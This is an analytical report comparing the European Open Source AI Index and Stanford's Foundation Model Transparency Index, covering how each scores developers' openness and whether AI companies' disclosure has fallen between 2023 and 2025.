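Readers can check a mark only while the evidence is still online. The team ran into this problem in May 2025, when Blankvoort and Jenia Jitsev, a researcher at the AI organisation LAION, examined Teuken for the European Open Source AI Index. Teuken's makers had received around €15 million from the German government, and Fraunhofer IAIS's press release *Multilingual and Open Source* called it a "commercially usable open source model". Blankvoort and Jitsev tried to trace its training data from the sources the makers had listed.

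One link, to a Slovenian dataset, led to an error page. A newer dataset had replaced an Irish one, and a Norwegian collection had lost its newspapers since Teuken's release. Two Swiss datasets required a University of Zürich account, and the links to Wikimedia's websites had never identified a dataset. The makers weren't necessarily being evasive, and they couldn't control what other people did with their own datasets. But because the makers hadn't published a full copy of the training data, nobody could have reassembled it from the links.

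The documentation for a whole model can disappear too. The German company Aleph Alpha long advertised a language model called Luminous, which the Radboud team considered adding to the index but couldn't locate. In September 2024 the company announced it was moving away from building its own models, and by February 2025 it had marked Luminous's details as deprecated. Dingemanse, writing for the European Open Source AI Index, wondered whether Luminous had ever been a working language model and suggested it might have been another provider's model under a new name.

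That suspicion looks unfounded. Fortune (2024) reported that Aleph Alpha released Luminous, a model for text and images in five languages, in April 2022. Aleph Alpha's *This is Luminous* offered an API and a "playground" where people could try the model. Luminous was probably available only through the company's own service, so outsiders had no copy to examine after the company changed course. The Radboud team added a later Aleph Alpha model, Pharia, which ranked 51st in August 2026.

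Archived copies can prevent some of this confusion. In their 2024 paper, Liesenfeld and Dingemanse linked companies' claims to dated copies in the Internet Archive, including a 19 July 2023 copy of Meta's Llama 2 announcement. If Meta rewrites that announcement, readers can still see that it called Llama 2 open source.

The index's 2026 entries for Teuken, OLMo and Mistral Large 3 link to live pages rather than archived copies. GitHub's version history preserves each old mark, its note and the address of the evidence, but not the document at that address. If a developer edits a model card, a later reader may think the auditor made a mistake when the auditor had read an earlier version. Saving an archived copy with every mark would fix this with little effort.

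### Entries that move to a new model

The team generally gives each model family one entry, updates it to the newest version, and judges the largest model in the family. This keeps the list short and useful for people choosing a model today. But according to its own readme, the index "fails to capture how models have evolved over time".

An index entry can keep its name while the model it describes changes. In the retired table, *OLMo* referred to OLMo 7B Instruct, which scored 12.5 out of 14. By April 2026, the European Open Source AI Index's *OLMo* entry described Olmo 3.1, a model released in December 2025 that is more than four times as large and has different weights and training data.

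Some of the evidence in the entry was not updated when its name changed to Olmo 3.1. The architecture link still led to a 2024 conference paper, which can't describe a model from late 2025. The architecture mark is probably right, because the entry also links to a detailed new preprint that covers the architecture. But a reader who followed only the architecture link would be reading about the wrong model.

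The entry for Mistral Large 3 had a more serious version of this problem. On 2 December 2025, the day Mistral AI released the model, Liesenfeld accused the company of open-washing in a short article for the European Open Source AI Index. Mistral had published the weights but not the training data, and Liesenfeld said it was conflating "open-weight" with "open-source". He pointed to Apertus as a more open European alternative and noted that Mistral had recently signed a letter in support of open data.

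The criticism about data was sound, but the article quoted nothing to support the charge of conflation. Mistral AI's model documentation, *Mistral Large 3* (2025), calls the model "open-weight".

The database took longer to update. In the version of 26 December 2025, the European Open Source AI Index's entry for Mistral Large 3 used the new name but still relied largely on documents about Mistral 7B, a 2023 model almost a hundred times smaller. The preprint, licence link and code repository were all for the older model. The entry also gave the wrong release date, February 2025.

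By 9 April 2026, someone had corrected the European Open Source AI Index entry for the Mistral model. The new version linked to the right weights and recorded that the team had found no preprint, training code or information about hardware. It also had a new mistake: the model card link led to MiniMax-M2.5, another company's model. The main criticism, that Mistral had disclosed nothing about its pretraining data, appeared in both versions. The entry will need another update, since Mistral's documentation labels the model as deprecated, gives 31 October 2026 as the deprecation date and recommends Mistral Large 4 instead.

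The team doesn't always keep one entry per family. Llama has five, for versions 2, 3, 3.1, 3.3 and 4, so readers can compare Meta's older models with its newer ones. To do the same with OLMo, they have to look for old versions of the database.

### Finding an old judgement

The list grew from 120 entries on 26 December 2025 to 123 on 27 August 2026. The team added EuroLLM, Baguettotron, Bielik and Jamba, and removed Mistral Large 2. It also updated at least six existing entries to newer models, including Kimi from K2 to K2.5 and Ling from 1T to 2.5-1T.

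Other entries kept their names but changed position, such as DeepSeek V3.2, which fell from 28th to 74th. One likely reason is that the team stopped counting packages and APIs during this period, but it may also have revised its judgement of the model. The public list doesn't show why the model fell, so anyone who wants to know has to compare old versions of the file.

GitHub keeps past versions of the index and shows which lines changed and when. It records even small edits, such as a 2025 change that only deleted seven lines crediting a contributor. This is very useful for someone investigating a particular mark, but an ordinary reader is unlikely to search through hundreds of changes to find out how open OLMo was in 2024.

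The team also occasionally publishes complete copies of the database, with permanent identifiers that researchers can cite. By September 2025 it had released two on GitHub. Researchers who use the rankings in a paper should cite one of these copies, or at least give the date, because the scores at the web address will change.

Saved copies also preserve mistakes. According to the description prepared for the May 2025 copy, a model gets the open mark for training data if its sources are "not open for inspection or shared". The stray "not" makes the rule for open almost the same as the rule for closed. The readme has the correct wording, so this is clearly a slip, but it could confuse someone who has only the saved description.

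### When developers disagree

The best-documented dispute is over Lumo, the assistant that Proton advertised as fully open source. Dingemanse (2025) wrote on 29 August that nothing about it was open. Proton replied on the social network Bluesky that Lumo was a service that used open models, including OLMo, and not a model itself. Proton referred readers to its privacy policy, which listed four models.

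Dingemanse added the reply to the article on 1 September but rejected its argument. The only open code he had found was for Lumo's mobile and web apps, and he compared Proton's claim to calling Windows open source because Microsoft has published the code of one small Windows program. Proton had not released the standing instructions it gives the models, or the method that decides which model answers a question. Dingemanse left the marks unchanged and invited Proton to publish more and send a pull request.

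Proton had a point that Lumo doesn't fit the index well. The index rates the openness of a base model's weights and data, but Lumo doesn't have a single base model, and Dingemanse conceded that it might not belong there. A year later, the index still included Lumo and listed its base model as "Undisclosed", even though Proton had named four. But Dingemanse was right on the main question, because users who don't know which model answered them or what instructions it received can't verify much about the service, however open its parts are.

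The European Open Source AI Index's *Teuken* entry has changed in the developer's favour. Blankvoort and Jitsev found no training code in May 2025. By April 2026, the entry linked to a training script, though it noted that the script was hard to find, and it also listed a peer-reviewed paper. In June 2026, the original article still said that no training code had been found, so anyone who read only the article would have had outdated information.

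The article also concludes that Teuken is comparable to DeepSeek in transparency, which seems inconsistent with the ranking. In August 2026, Teuken was 23rd and DeepSeek R1 was 66th. LAION, Jitsev's organisation, is a partner of the index and has its own model in the list. The article gives Jitsev's affiliation but doesn't mention the partnership.

The articles are also confusing because they display the current ranking instead of the one from the day of publication. The Lumo article calls OLMo the "current leading openness champion", but OLMo is now fourth in the table beside it. A dated picture of the table would solve this.

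### Who maintains and pays for it

Other researchers can reuse the data if they cite it. Roser Batlle-Roca and other music researchers adapted the framework to create MusGO, an index of music-generating models, and divided its features into "essential" and "desirable" ones. Kalra and Dingemanse (2025) report that the Radboud team built on MusGO to double its own coverage of audio models.

The European Open Source AI Index is a non-profit project at Radboud University's Centre of Language and Speech Technology, not an EU body. The university's Centre for Language Studies and the Dutch Research Council support it. The council also funds Dingemanse's wider research programme through a grant from 2024 to 2029. The website names no AI company among the index's supporters, which matters because the index ranks companies' products.

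The European Open Source AI Index has listed six people on its team, including the two founders, who have other academic duties, and Blankvoort, who was a student at the time. They mark 123 models on 12 features each, so they have nearly 1,500 marks to keep current. If each check took five minutes, one person would need about three working weeks to check them all, and some marks would be out of date again by then.

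The team hopes to eventually share this work with a wider community, but it received few outside contributions in 2025, which suggests that this will be difficult. It published ten news articles in 2025, according to the European Open Source AI Index's *News overview*, but had added none in 2026 by late August, although it was still updating the database.

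## How does the yearly Foundation Model Transparency Index score companies?

The Stanford team's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on 100 yes-or-no questions, with one point for each satisfactory answer. (A foundation model is a large general-purpose model, such as a language model or an image generator, that its developer or other firms build products on.) Only one question covers whether anyone can download the model's weights, so releasing them does little by itself to raise a company's score.

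The team has published three editions, in October 2023, May 2024 and December 2025. It rewrote most of the questions for the third, which is the edition described here.

### What earns a point

Wan and colleagues call each question an indicator and sort the 100 indicators into three groups. The 34 "upstream" indicators cover what a company used to build its model, including data, computing power, code and money. Data accounts for 20 of these and computing power for nine. The 30 "model" indicators cover the model's design, tests and release. The 36 "downstream" indicators cover who uses the model, what the company forbids, and how it handles problems after release.

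Each indicator has a rule for earning the point and an invented example of an answer that would earn it. The first indicator covers how the developer acquires its training data. Its rule lists the main methods, such as crawling the web, licensing data and generating it with other models, and the company has to say which it uses. IBM named four methods and got the point, according to the *IBM Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), which houses the index. OpenAI wrote that it trained its o3 model on "diverse datasets, including" public information from the internet, information from partners, and material from users, trainers and researchers. That wording doesn't make clear whether the list is complete. The scorers found the answer too unclear for a point, according to CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*.

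Another indicator requires a company to disclose both the type and amount of hardware used for the final training run. IBM passed by reporting 768 Nvidia H100 chips. Meta named the same type of chip and reported 7.38 million chip-hours, but not the number of chips. That total could mean 1,000 chips running for ten months or 10,000 running for one. Meta therefore scored the same on this indicator as OpenAI, which disclosed nothing about its hardware. The Radboud team could have marked Meta's disclosure "partial".

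One of the hardest indicators, which no company passed, concerns the overlap between training data and test questions. To pass, a company has to report the overlap for every capability test whose results it publishes and explain how it measured that overlap. The index's example of a passing answer gives a percentage for each test, such as 1.6% for a coding test.

Companies can also earn points by stating that they don't do something. IBM said it doesn't train its Granite models on customers' prompts, which earned it two points, one for naming the sources of such data and one for telling users about it. IBM also said it had acquired no new data from human workers, which earned it three more, for the data's sources, the workers' instructions, and their pay and conditions. This is defensible, because a clear denial is informative and a company shouldn't lose points for not training on its customers'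 conversations. But IBM got five points for two short statements, while a company that does employ such workers has to describe their pay, location and protections to earn one point.

On the indicator for free API credits for researchers, a company can score lower than a less generous one because the indicator measures disclosure. OpenAI runs a public programme that offers researchers up to $1,000 each and reviews applications every three months. It got no point because the scorers found that it hadn't disclosed its selection criteria or a policy on timing. IBM got the point because it disclosed that it offers credits only to partners, such as academics in its joint laboratory with MIT, and has no programme for the general public.

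### From questions to scores

The team wrote the 2025 indicators between January and March that year, and outside reviewers and an advisory board checked them in the spring. The team began contacting companies in late April. It scored each company on one flagship model, which participating companies chose with the team's advice, based on the resources behind the model, its capabilities and its effect on society.

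Assessing each company on one model keeps the work manageable, but that model may not be typical of the company. The team assessed Mistral on Medium 3, which was available only through an API, so Mistral counts as a closed developer in the 2025 index even though it has released the weights of other models.

Companies that took part had four weeks to write a report answering all 100 questions, and could ask for up to two more weeks. The index team wrote the reports for the other companies, using company websites, code repositories, model cards, papers and regulatory filings, with some help from an AI search agent. It accepted only what the companies themselves had said. For example, the Associated Press is reportedly a source of licensed data for OpenAI, as the rule for that indicator mentions, but OpenAI earned no points on it because it hadn't named any sources itself.

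Two team members then scored every answer separately and settled their disagreements by discussion. In August and September, the team sent draft scores to all 13 companies, including those that hadn't written a report. Companies had a week to send a first reply, and many followed up with emails and meetings, which usually raised their scores. The team published the results on 9 December 2025, after about a year of work.

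### Who gets in

The index team contacted 23 companies, and seven agreed to write reports: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer. The team itself wrote reports on six others that it considered too important to leave out. Anthropic and xAI were at the technical frontier, DeepSeek and Alibaba were leading Chinese developers, Midjourney represented image models, and Mistral represented Europe.

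The other ten received no score. Wan and colleagues name nine of them. Zhipu AI and Stability AI didn't reply, and 01.AI, Adobe, Apple, Baidu, Cohere, Microsoft and Nvidia declined.

Wan and colleagues report three of the explanations they heard, but don't say which company gave which. One company said it didn't see itself as an AI developer, another said its team was too busy, and a third said this kind of transparency wasn't appropriate for a company that focuses on business customers. This last reason is hard to accept, because the three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses. Being too busy is more understandable, since a company has to collect answers from several departments and decide which it can publish.

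The team also leaves out universities and non-profit organisations, arguing that they naturally behave differently from businesses. This excludes AllenAI, BigScience and the Swiss AI Initiative, whose models are near the top of the Radboud list. IBM has the highest score among the companies assessed, but this doesn't show that it is more transparent than AllenAI, which makes OLMo.

The overall average of 40.69 depends heavily on which companies were scored. The seven that wrote their own reports average 54 points, compared with 25 for the six that didn't. If the team had scored all 23 companies, and the other ten had averaged 25, the overall average would have been about 34.

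Nobody knows what those ten would have scored. Companies that decline to take part are probably less forthcoming than most, which would explain some of the gap between 54 and 25. The gap also exists because a company writing its own report can include facts that outsiders could never find, such as how many of its staff work on safety. The average is best read as a description of these 13 companies, not an estimate for the whole industry. It also gives AI21 Labs as much weight as OpenAI, which has far more users.

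### The 2025 scores

| Company | Model | Weights | Who wrote the report | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | Open | Company | 95 |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | Closed | Company | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | Open | Company | 66 |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | Closed | Index team | 46 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | Closed | Company | 41 |
| Amazon | Nova Premier | Closed | Company | 39 |
| OpenAI | o3 | Closed | Company | 35 |
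| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | Open | Index team | 32 |
| Meta | Llama 4 | Open | Company | 31 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | Open | Index team | 26 |
| Mistral | Medium 3 | Closed | Index team | 18 |
| Midjourney | Midjourney V7 | Closed | Index team | 14 |
| xAI | Grok 3 | Closed | Index team | 14 |

One passage in the paper by Wan and colleagues gives Anthropic 43 points and Meta 28, figures that may be left over from a draft. The published average matches the scores in the table instead. Like the table, the team's summary for Stanford HAI, *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), gives Meta 31.

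IBM raises the average considerably. The other 12 companies average 36, and the middle score of all 13 is OpenAI's 35. Every company earned four of the points, for publishing terms of use, a log of changes, a description of who may use the model, and a list of permitted and prohibited uses. Companies have commercial and legal reasons to publish all four, so even xAI's and Midjourney's scores of 14 include some points that took little extra effort.

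Companies with similar total scores can disclose quite different information. Google and Amazon are only two points apart, but they differ on 18 indicators. Google passed ten of these and Amazon passed the other eight. Anthropic and OpenAI are 11 points apart but have more in common, since OpenAI passed only two indicators that Anthropic didn't.

### What companies disclose and withhold

Companies did worst on the upstream indicators, averaging 9.2 points out of 34. They averaged 13.8 out of 30 on the indicators about the model and 17.8 out of 36 on those about its use. The range was also widest upstream, where IBM earned every point and Midjourney and Mistral earned none.

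Five indicators cover the size, languages and subject matter of the training data, whether any third party has access to it, and whether outsiders could replicate it. Eight of the 13 companies earned none of these points. The other five, Alibaba, DeepSeek, IBM, Meta and Writer, disclosed the size. IBM disclosed much more, reporting 12 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and estimating that about 80% of the documents other than code were in English. It was also the only company to name the suppliers of its licensed data.

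Stanford HAI's claim that IBM gives outside researchers enough detail to replicate its training data seems too generous. To earn the point in the index, a company must list the public datasets it used and those available from third parties, but it doesn't have to share datasets it made itself. IBM used some of its own that aren't public, so researchers could gather a good part of its training data from the list, but not all of it.

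**Computing power.** Nine companies said whose computers they had used, but no other indicator on computing power was met by more than half of the companies. IBM and Writer earned all nine points on the topic, and DeepSeek came third with four. Wan and colleagues note that the models thought to have needed the most computing power come from the companies that disclose the least about it.

Ten companies disclosed nothing about the energy, carbon or water involved in training. Meta reported emissions of 1,999 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent for Llama 4, and a second figure of zero after accounting for its renewable energy purchases. IBM published the calculation behind its estimate, so anyone can check it or substitute a different assumption. It multiplied 832,102 chip-hours by 700 watts per chip and by 1.3 for the data centre's overheads, which gives about 757 megawatt-hours. It then multiplied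 that by the average carbon intensity of US electricity to get about 295 tonnes.

Google said it withheld such figures because exact numbers for computing power, combined with other details of a model, could help competitors work out its methods and attackers reverse-engineer its systems. This is plausible for a company at the frontier. IBM's figures were for a model with only 8 billion parameters (another word for weights), so it probably had less to lose. The same argument applies to energy use, since outsiders could use it to estimate computing power. But it doesn't explain why a company would withhold which languages are in its data. Anthropic was less specific, repeating one sentence about proprietary information for 27 of the 100 indicators.

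No company published detailed figures on how much people use its flagship model, yet Writer earned all five points for usage data. A company can pass some indicators by explaining that another party holds the information, and Wan and colleagues report that IBM and Writer said they lacked usage information from the businesses that run their models. Anthropic earned only three points, although it had published an analysis of a million conversations with Claude and studies of the work people use it for. Readers will learn more about what people do with AI from Anthropic than from Writer, even though Anthropic scored lower.

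Twelve companies published test results for their models' capabilities; Midjourney was the only one that didn't. Only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts needed to repeat all the tests. OpenAI pointed to two public collections of its testing code, but the scorers found these didn't cover everything it had reported.

Companies disclosed less about risks. Four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) published risk tests when they released their models, and only IBM's were reproducible. Only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published evidence of how well their safeguards worked, and none of them made those tests reproducible. IBM missed two of the 30 points for the model itself, one for reproducible safeguard tests and one for the overlap between training and test data.

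OpenAI did much better on risks and safeguards than it did overall. It earned three of the five points on risks and four of the five on safeguards, while Writer earned two of five on each. A buyer who cares mainly about safety testing could reasonably rank OpenAI above Writer, even though Writer's total is more than twice as high.

### Open or closed, business or consumer

The five open-weight developers average 50 points and the eight others 35, but this is weak evidence that open-weight developers tend to be more transparent. Among them, IBM and AI21 Labs average 80.5, while Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta average just under 30. Comparing medians reverses the order, with 32 (DeepSeek's score) for the open-weight developers and 37 for the others. With groups this small, a single company can change the result.

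The difference between business and consumer companies looks stronger. The team called a company business-focused if it offered its flagship model through its own API but had no mobile app, consumer-focused if it had only an app, and hybrid if it had both.

| Type of company | Number | Average score | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business-focused | 4 | 68 | 39–95 |
| Hybrid | 7 | 30 | 14–46 |
| Consumer-focused | 2 | 22.5 | 14–31 |

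Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers demand more information because they take on some of a model's risks when they build products with it. That makes sense, since a bank, unlike most chatbot users, has lawyers who will ask where the training data came from.

The gap has at least two other possible explanations. One is that companies that wrote their own reports generally scored higher, and all four business-focused companies did so, compared with only three of the other nine. Among companies that wrote their own reports, the gap is smaller but still large, at 68 points for the four business-focused companies and 36 for Google, Meta and OpenAI.

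The rules may also suit companies that sell to businesses. IBM began its answer about customers' prompts with "As a B2B company". A company that doesn't train on its customers' data can pass the related questions by saying so, while one that runs a popular chatbot and learns from its conversations has more to explain. Selling to businesses may encourage disclosure but doesn't ensure it. Amazon is in the business-focused group and scored only 39, below both Google and Anthropic.

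### Can outsiders contest a score?

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse complained in 2024 that outsiders couldn't contest individual data points. To do that, an outsider needs to see the evidence behind a point and have some way to get the point changed.

Stanford CRFM (2025) publishes a report on each of the 13 companies. For every indicator, the IBM and OpenAI reports give the score, the company's answer, the scorers' reason and the rule they applied. The team had already published some of this information in May 2024. For example, Stanford CRFM's *IBM* (2024) shows that IBM earned a point for disclosing that its training data contained 2.5 trillion tokens. It links to the source but doesn't give the scorers' reason for the point.

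The 2025 reports contain enough detail for readers to challenge individual points. IBM earned a point for stating that Granite isn't derived from any other model. In the same report, IBM says it used Mixtral and Phi models to generate some of Granite's training data. Under the scoring rule, deriving a model includes distillation, in which one model learns from another's output. A strict scorer might therefore have refused the point, even though IBM disclosed the facts.

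IBM's answers on computing power are also open to question. The team scored Granite 3.3, but many of the figures are for Granite 3.0. IBM reports 768 chips, 120 days and 832,102 chip-hours, but 768 chips running continuously for 120 days would amount to about 2.2 million chip-hours. Pauses in training might explain the gap. Readers can ask IBM about it only because the team published the company's individual answers as well as a total score.

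Being able to check IBM's answers matters especially because the Stanford institutes that house the index have partnerships with IBM and Google. Wan and colleagues disclose these partnerships and say they didn't affect the scores. Google scored 41 points, which suggests that a partnership doesn't guarantee a good result.

The other half of the complaint still holds, because only companies can see and dispute their draft scores before publication. An outside researcher or writer who thinks OpenAI got too much or too little credit has no formal way to appeal. The Stanford team could offer one, as the Radboud team does, by inviting public comments on the draft reports for a few weeks. This would make the year-long process slightly longer.

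Without that, outsiders can publish their objections and hope the team takes them into account in the next edition. Wan and colleagues mention a 2026 edition in their paper, but in July 2026 the index's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), still listed the December 2025 results as the latest. In the meantime, the non-profit Partnership on AI published a separate report that also covers 13 developers. According to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026), that report tracks what the developers disclose about the effects of their models after release, so it covers only part of what the Stanford team measures.

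## Are language models becoming more or less open, and can scores from different years be compared?

Developers probably disclose less about how they build their newest models than they did a few years ago. The best-known figures, the average scores in the Stanford index, rose from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 and then fell to about 41 in 2025, but the decline in disclosure is smaller and more uneven than that drop suggests.

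The index measures transparency, so its average can fall even as more companies release model weights. The Stanford team scored nine companies in both 2024 and 2025. Between those editions, AI21 Labs and IBM switched from a closed flagship model to an open-weight one, Mistral switched from open-weight to closed, and Meta's flagship stayed open-weight. Among these nine, the number with open-weight flagships therefore rose from two to three, while seven lost points.

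### What changed besides disclosure

A company's score can change because the company changes how much it discloses or because the team measures differently. The team changed three parts of its method between editions.

| | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |
| Questions | The original 100 | The same 100 | 9 kept, 36 adapted from old ones, 55 new |
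| Companies | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Who compiled the evidence | The Stanford team | All 14 companies | 7 companies, and the team for the other 6 |

The questions and the standard for earning a point stayed the same from 2023 to 2024, but the way evidence was gathered changed. For the first edition, the team searched the web for information companies had already published. For the second, companies answered all 100 questions themselves and could include facts they had never made public (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1*). Those new facts added about 14 points to the 2024 average of 58, so the average would have been about 44 based only on information that was already public.

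The most extreme case is AI21 Labs, whose score rose from 25 to 75 even though the team assessed the same model, Jurassic-2, in both years. OpenAI, also assessed on the same model both times, gained one point. The public did learn more about Jurassic-2, but the 2023 score measured what AI21 Labs had disclosed without being asked, while the later score measured what it would disclose when asked.

The change of companies mattered little that year. Bommasani and colleagues found that the six newcomers averaged only about one point less than the eight returning developers, and that the returning developers rose by 19 points on average, close to the overall rise of 21. (One of the eight had returned only loosely. In 2023 the team scored Hugging Face together with BigScience for BloomZ, and in 2024 it scored Hugging Face together with two other partners for a different model, StarCoder.)

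In 2025 the team changed the questions, the companies and the source of evidence. Five developers from 2024 dropped out of the index: Adept, Aleph Alpha, Microsoft, Stability AI and the StarCoder group, which had the top score of 85. The five had averaged about 63 points, while the four newcomers, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, averaged 21.5.

Because of that swap, the average would have dropped from 58 to 45 even if the nine remaining companies had all kept their 2024 scores. Those nine companies' lower scores account for the other four points of the fall, from 45 to 41. Part of the 13-point drop may come from the new questions and the lack of company-written reports, since both affected the newcomers' scores. Even so, most of the fall from 58 to 41 comes from the change in which companies were scored rather than from companies withdrawing information.

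The source of the evidence matters most for questions about how a company built its model. Wan and colleagues found that 59% of these "upstream" questions earned points only in reports that companies wrote themselves, compared with 17% of questions about the model and 22% of questions about its use. A company that stops writing its own report can therefore lose many upstream points without taking anything offline.

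### The same companies each year

One way to handle a changing list of companies is to average only those that appear in every edition, which statisticians call a constant panel. Six companies appear in all three.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
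| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Total | 215 | 323 | 258 |
| Average (total ÷ 6) | 35.8 | 53.8 | 43.0 |

The average for these six rose by 18 points and then fell by about 11, ending seven points above where it started. The overall average ended only about four points up, and Wan and colleagues describe it as back to 2023 levels.

But the seven-point gain comes entirely from AI21 Labs and Amazon, which started with the lowest scores and gained 41 and 27 points over the two years. The other four companies lost a combined 25 points. Transparency therefore appears to have improved by the panel's average but declined among the companies behind the best-known chatbots.

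Researchers can make the comparison between 2024 and 2025 even stricter, because more companies appear in both editions and some wrote their own reports both times.

| Companies included | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone scored that year | 57.9 | 40.7 | −17.2 |
| The six scored in all three editions | 53.8 | 43.0 | −10.8 |
| The nine scored in both 2024 and 2025 | 55.3 | 49.2 | −6.1 |
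| The seven of those nine that wrote their own reports both times | 56.0 | 54.1 | −1.9 |

With the companies and the source of evidence held constant, the average barely moves, but it is a poor summary of the seven companies, whose scores have spread out. IBM rose by 31 points and Writer by 16, while the other five all fell, Meta by 29. The median score dropped from 56 to 41, and the gap between the highest and lowest grew from 34 points to 64.

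The last panel is also biased, because a company that agrees to fill in a 100-question report two years running is probably keener on transparency than one that stops. Mistral wrote its own report in 2024 but not in 2025, and its score fell from 55 to 18, so leaving it out makes the trend look better. But Mistral's fall is hard to interpret, because the team scored the open-weight Mistral 7B in 2024 and the closed Medium 3 in 2025, using different questions and a different source of evidence.

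### Why the new questions still get in the way

Comparing the same companies each year doesn't account for changes in the questions, some of which Wan and colleagues made stricter. In 2024, a company could earn a point for clearly describing several things its model could do, even if the description was incomplete. The team decided that knowing a language model can generate text wasn't useful, so in 2025 companies had to list the capabilities they had specifically trained for after base training.

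The overall score for capabilities fell from 89% to 40%, even though 12 of the 13 companies published test results showing what their models can do. Most of the drop probably comes from harder questions, and some from a different set of companies being scored.

Other changes made points easier to earn. Companies now have to name only their five largest sources of each type of data, instead of accounting for all of them. They can also get credit for saying that they lack a piece of information and naming whoever has it. The 2024 scoring was generous in a different way, as Bommasani and colleagues usually gave a company the point if it had half earned it, though they said then that they might become stricter. Nobody has worked out whether the 2025 changes lowered a typical company's score by two points or by fifteen.

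Rankings are somewhat safer to compare than total scores, because harder questions should lower every company's score. Among the six long-standing companies, Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second in 2023, but last and second-last in 2025. Tougher marking alone doesn't easily explain that reversal. The topics the team added may partly explain it, since a new question about business customers, for example, is easier for some companies than for others.

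The Radboud index has a similar problem. Changes to its licence rule moved RAIL licences from partial to open to closed. Any long-running index faces this problem. Bommasani and colleagues point to the Human Development Index, a measure of countries' wellbeing that its makers revised several times in the 1990s and 2000s, largely in response to academic criticism. It remains one of the most trusted measures of its kind.

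Freezing the questions would also have a drawback. The 2023 list had no question about synthetic training data or about the protocols that let a model work with other software as an agent. A company could have kept a perfect score while disclosing nothing about some of the most important recent changes in how developers build and use models.

### Disclosures that disappeared

What companies disclosed is more direct evidence of decline than their scores. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed that it had trained Jurassic-2 on a dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens, using 6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations and between 570,000 and 760,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity, and that training had produced 200–300 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. (Wan and colleagues print the last range as 2–300, which looks like a typo.)

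In 2025 AI21 Labs, which has the third-highest score in that year's index, disclosed none of these figures for its new model, Jamba 1.6, and referred readers to its cloud providers' sustainability programmes. It also gave less precise hardware figures. For the older model it had listed 768 chips of one type and 2,048 of another, but for Jamba it gave a rough total of 1,500 and an approximate split between the two suppliers.

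Meta had said it used 16,000 chips of a named type, but for Llama 4 it gave only chip-hours. Its technical report on Llama 2 had listed categories of content the model should avoid, such as illegal activities and unqualified medical advice. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, and Wan and colleagues found no equivalent list. Meta also lost the credit it had earned for describing the stages of training, each stage's objective, and the instructions it gave to people who wrote training data.

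OpenAI used to name Microsoft Azure as its provider of computing power, but it stopped naming a provider. Its safety document for GPT-4 explained how the company combined human reviewers with automated systems to catch misuse, and when it would warn, suspend or ban a user. The equivalent document for o3 gave much less detail about enforcement.

These losses are more convincing than a fall in the average because each one concerns a single company and a single topic. However, Wan and colleagues chose them as examples and don't give a full count of gains and losses on the nine questions they kept. AI21 Labs left its figures for Jurassic-2 public but declined to publish the same figures for its next model, which customers are now buying.

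A company's score can't fall because of information it never disclosed. According to Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI* (2024), OpenAI scored zero for disclosing the size of GPT-4's training data. It scored zero again for o3, so its secrecy about this adds nothing to a measured decline.

A comparison across all three years is easiest to defend for computing power, because Wan and colleagues left those questions mostly unchanged, though they added a few. Companies earned on average 17% of the available points in 2023, 51% in 2024 and 26% in 2025. Without IBM and Writer, the 2025 figure would have been 12%. Most of the 2024 gain on this topic seems to have disappeared, although the companies included in the average had changed.

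### Old and new models under one set of rules

Researchers can also get around the changing questions by applying one set of rules to models of different ages. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) does this for 41 releases from 17 model families. It uses 24 of Stanford's 2025 questions, all about base training, or pretraining. Seven cover how the developer acquired its data, three how it processed the data, five the data's properties and four computing power. The other five cover the training stages, their objectives, the code, any earlier models the new one was built from, and the overlap between training data and test questions.

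Islam and Zaman worked from each release's technical report and related official material, such as model cards and code repositories. They counted an earlier document only if the developer said explicitly that it still applied. ChatGPT extracted evidence and proposed scores, and then each researcher in turn checked every score against the sources.

The releases averaged 8.9 out of 24 possible points, and the highest score was 18, for Cerebras-GPT. The 27 releases classed as open-weight averaged 5.2, and the 14 classed as open source or reproducible averaged 16.1. Islam and Zaman warn that this gap is partly a result of their method, since they used access to code and data both to classify the releases and to score them.

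Ten of the families had more than one release, which allowed 24 comparisons between consecutive releases in the same family. The score fell in 11 comparisons, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. Across all 24, the newer releases lost 38 points that their predecessors had earned and gained 28 new ones.

| Family | Scores out of 24, oldest to newest | Points gained | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
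| Llama (Meta) | 10, 6, 8 | 7 | 9 |
| Falcon | 10, 4, 7, 6 | 3 | 7 |
| Gemma (Google) | 5, 5, 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 5, 3, 3, 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Phi (Microsoft) | 5, 9, 7, 3 | 7 | 9 |
| DeepSeek | 6, 6, 6, 5, 4, 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Mistral | 1, 1, 3 | 2 | 0 |
| OLMo (AllenAI) | 15, 17, 17 | 5 | 3 |
| K2 (LLM360, unrelated to Kimi K2) | 17, 15 | 0 | 2 |
| Marin | 16, 16 | 0 | 0 |

From the first release to the last, scores fell in six families, rose in two and ended level in two. The average decline was small, at one point per family. The 17 changes in score split 11 to 6, and coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time. Islam and Zaman don't treat their comparisons as a statistical sample, and they draw the safer conclusion that later releases don't consistently disclose what earlier ones did.

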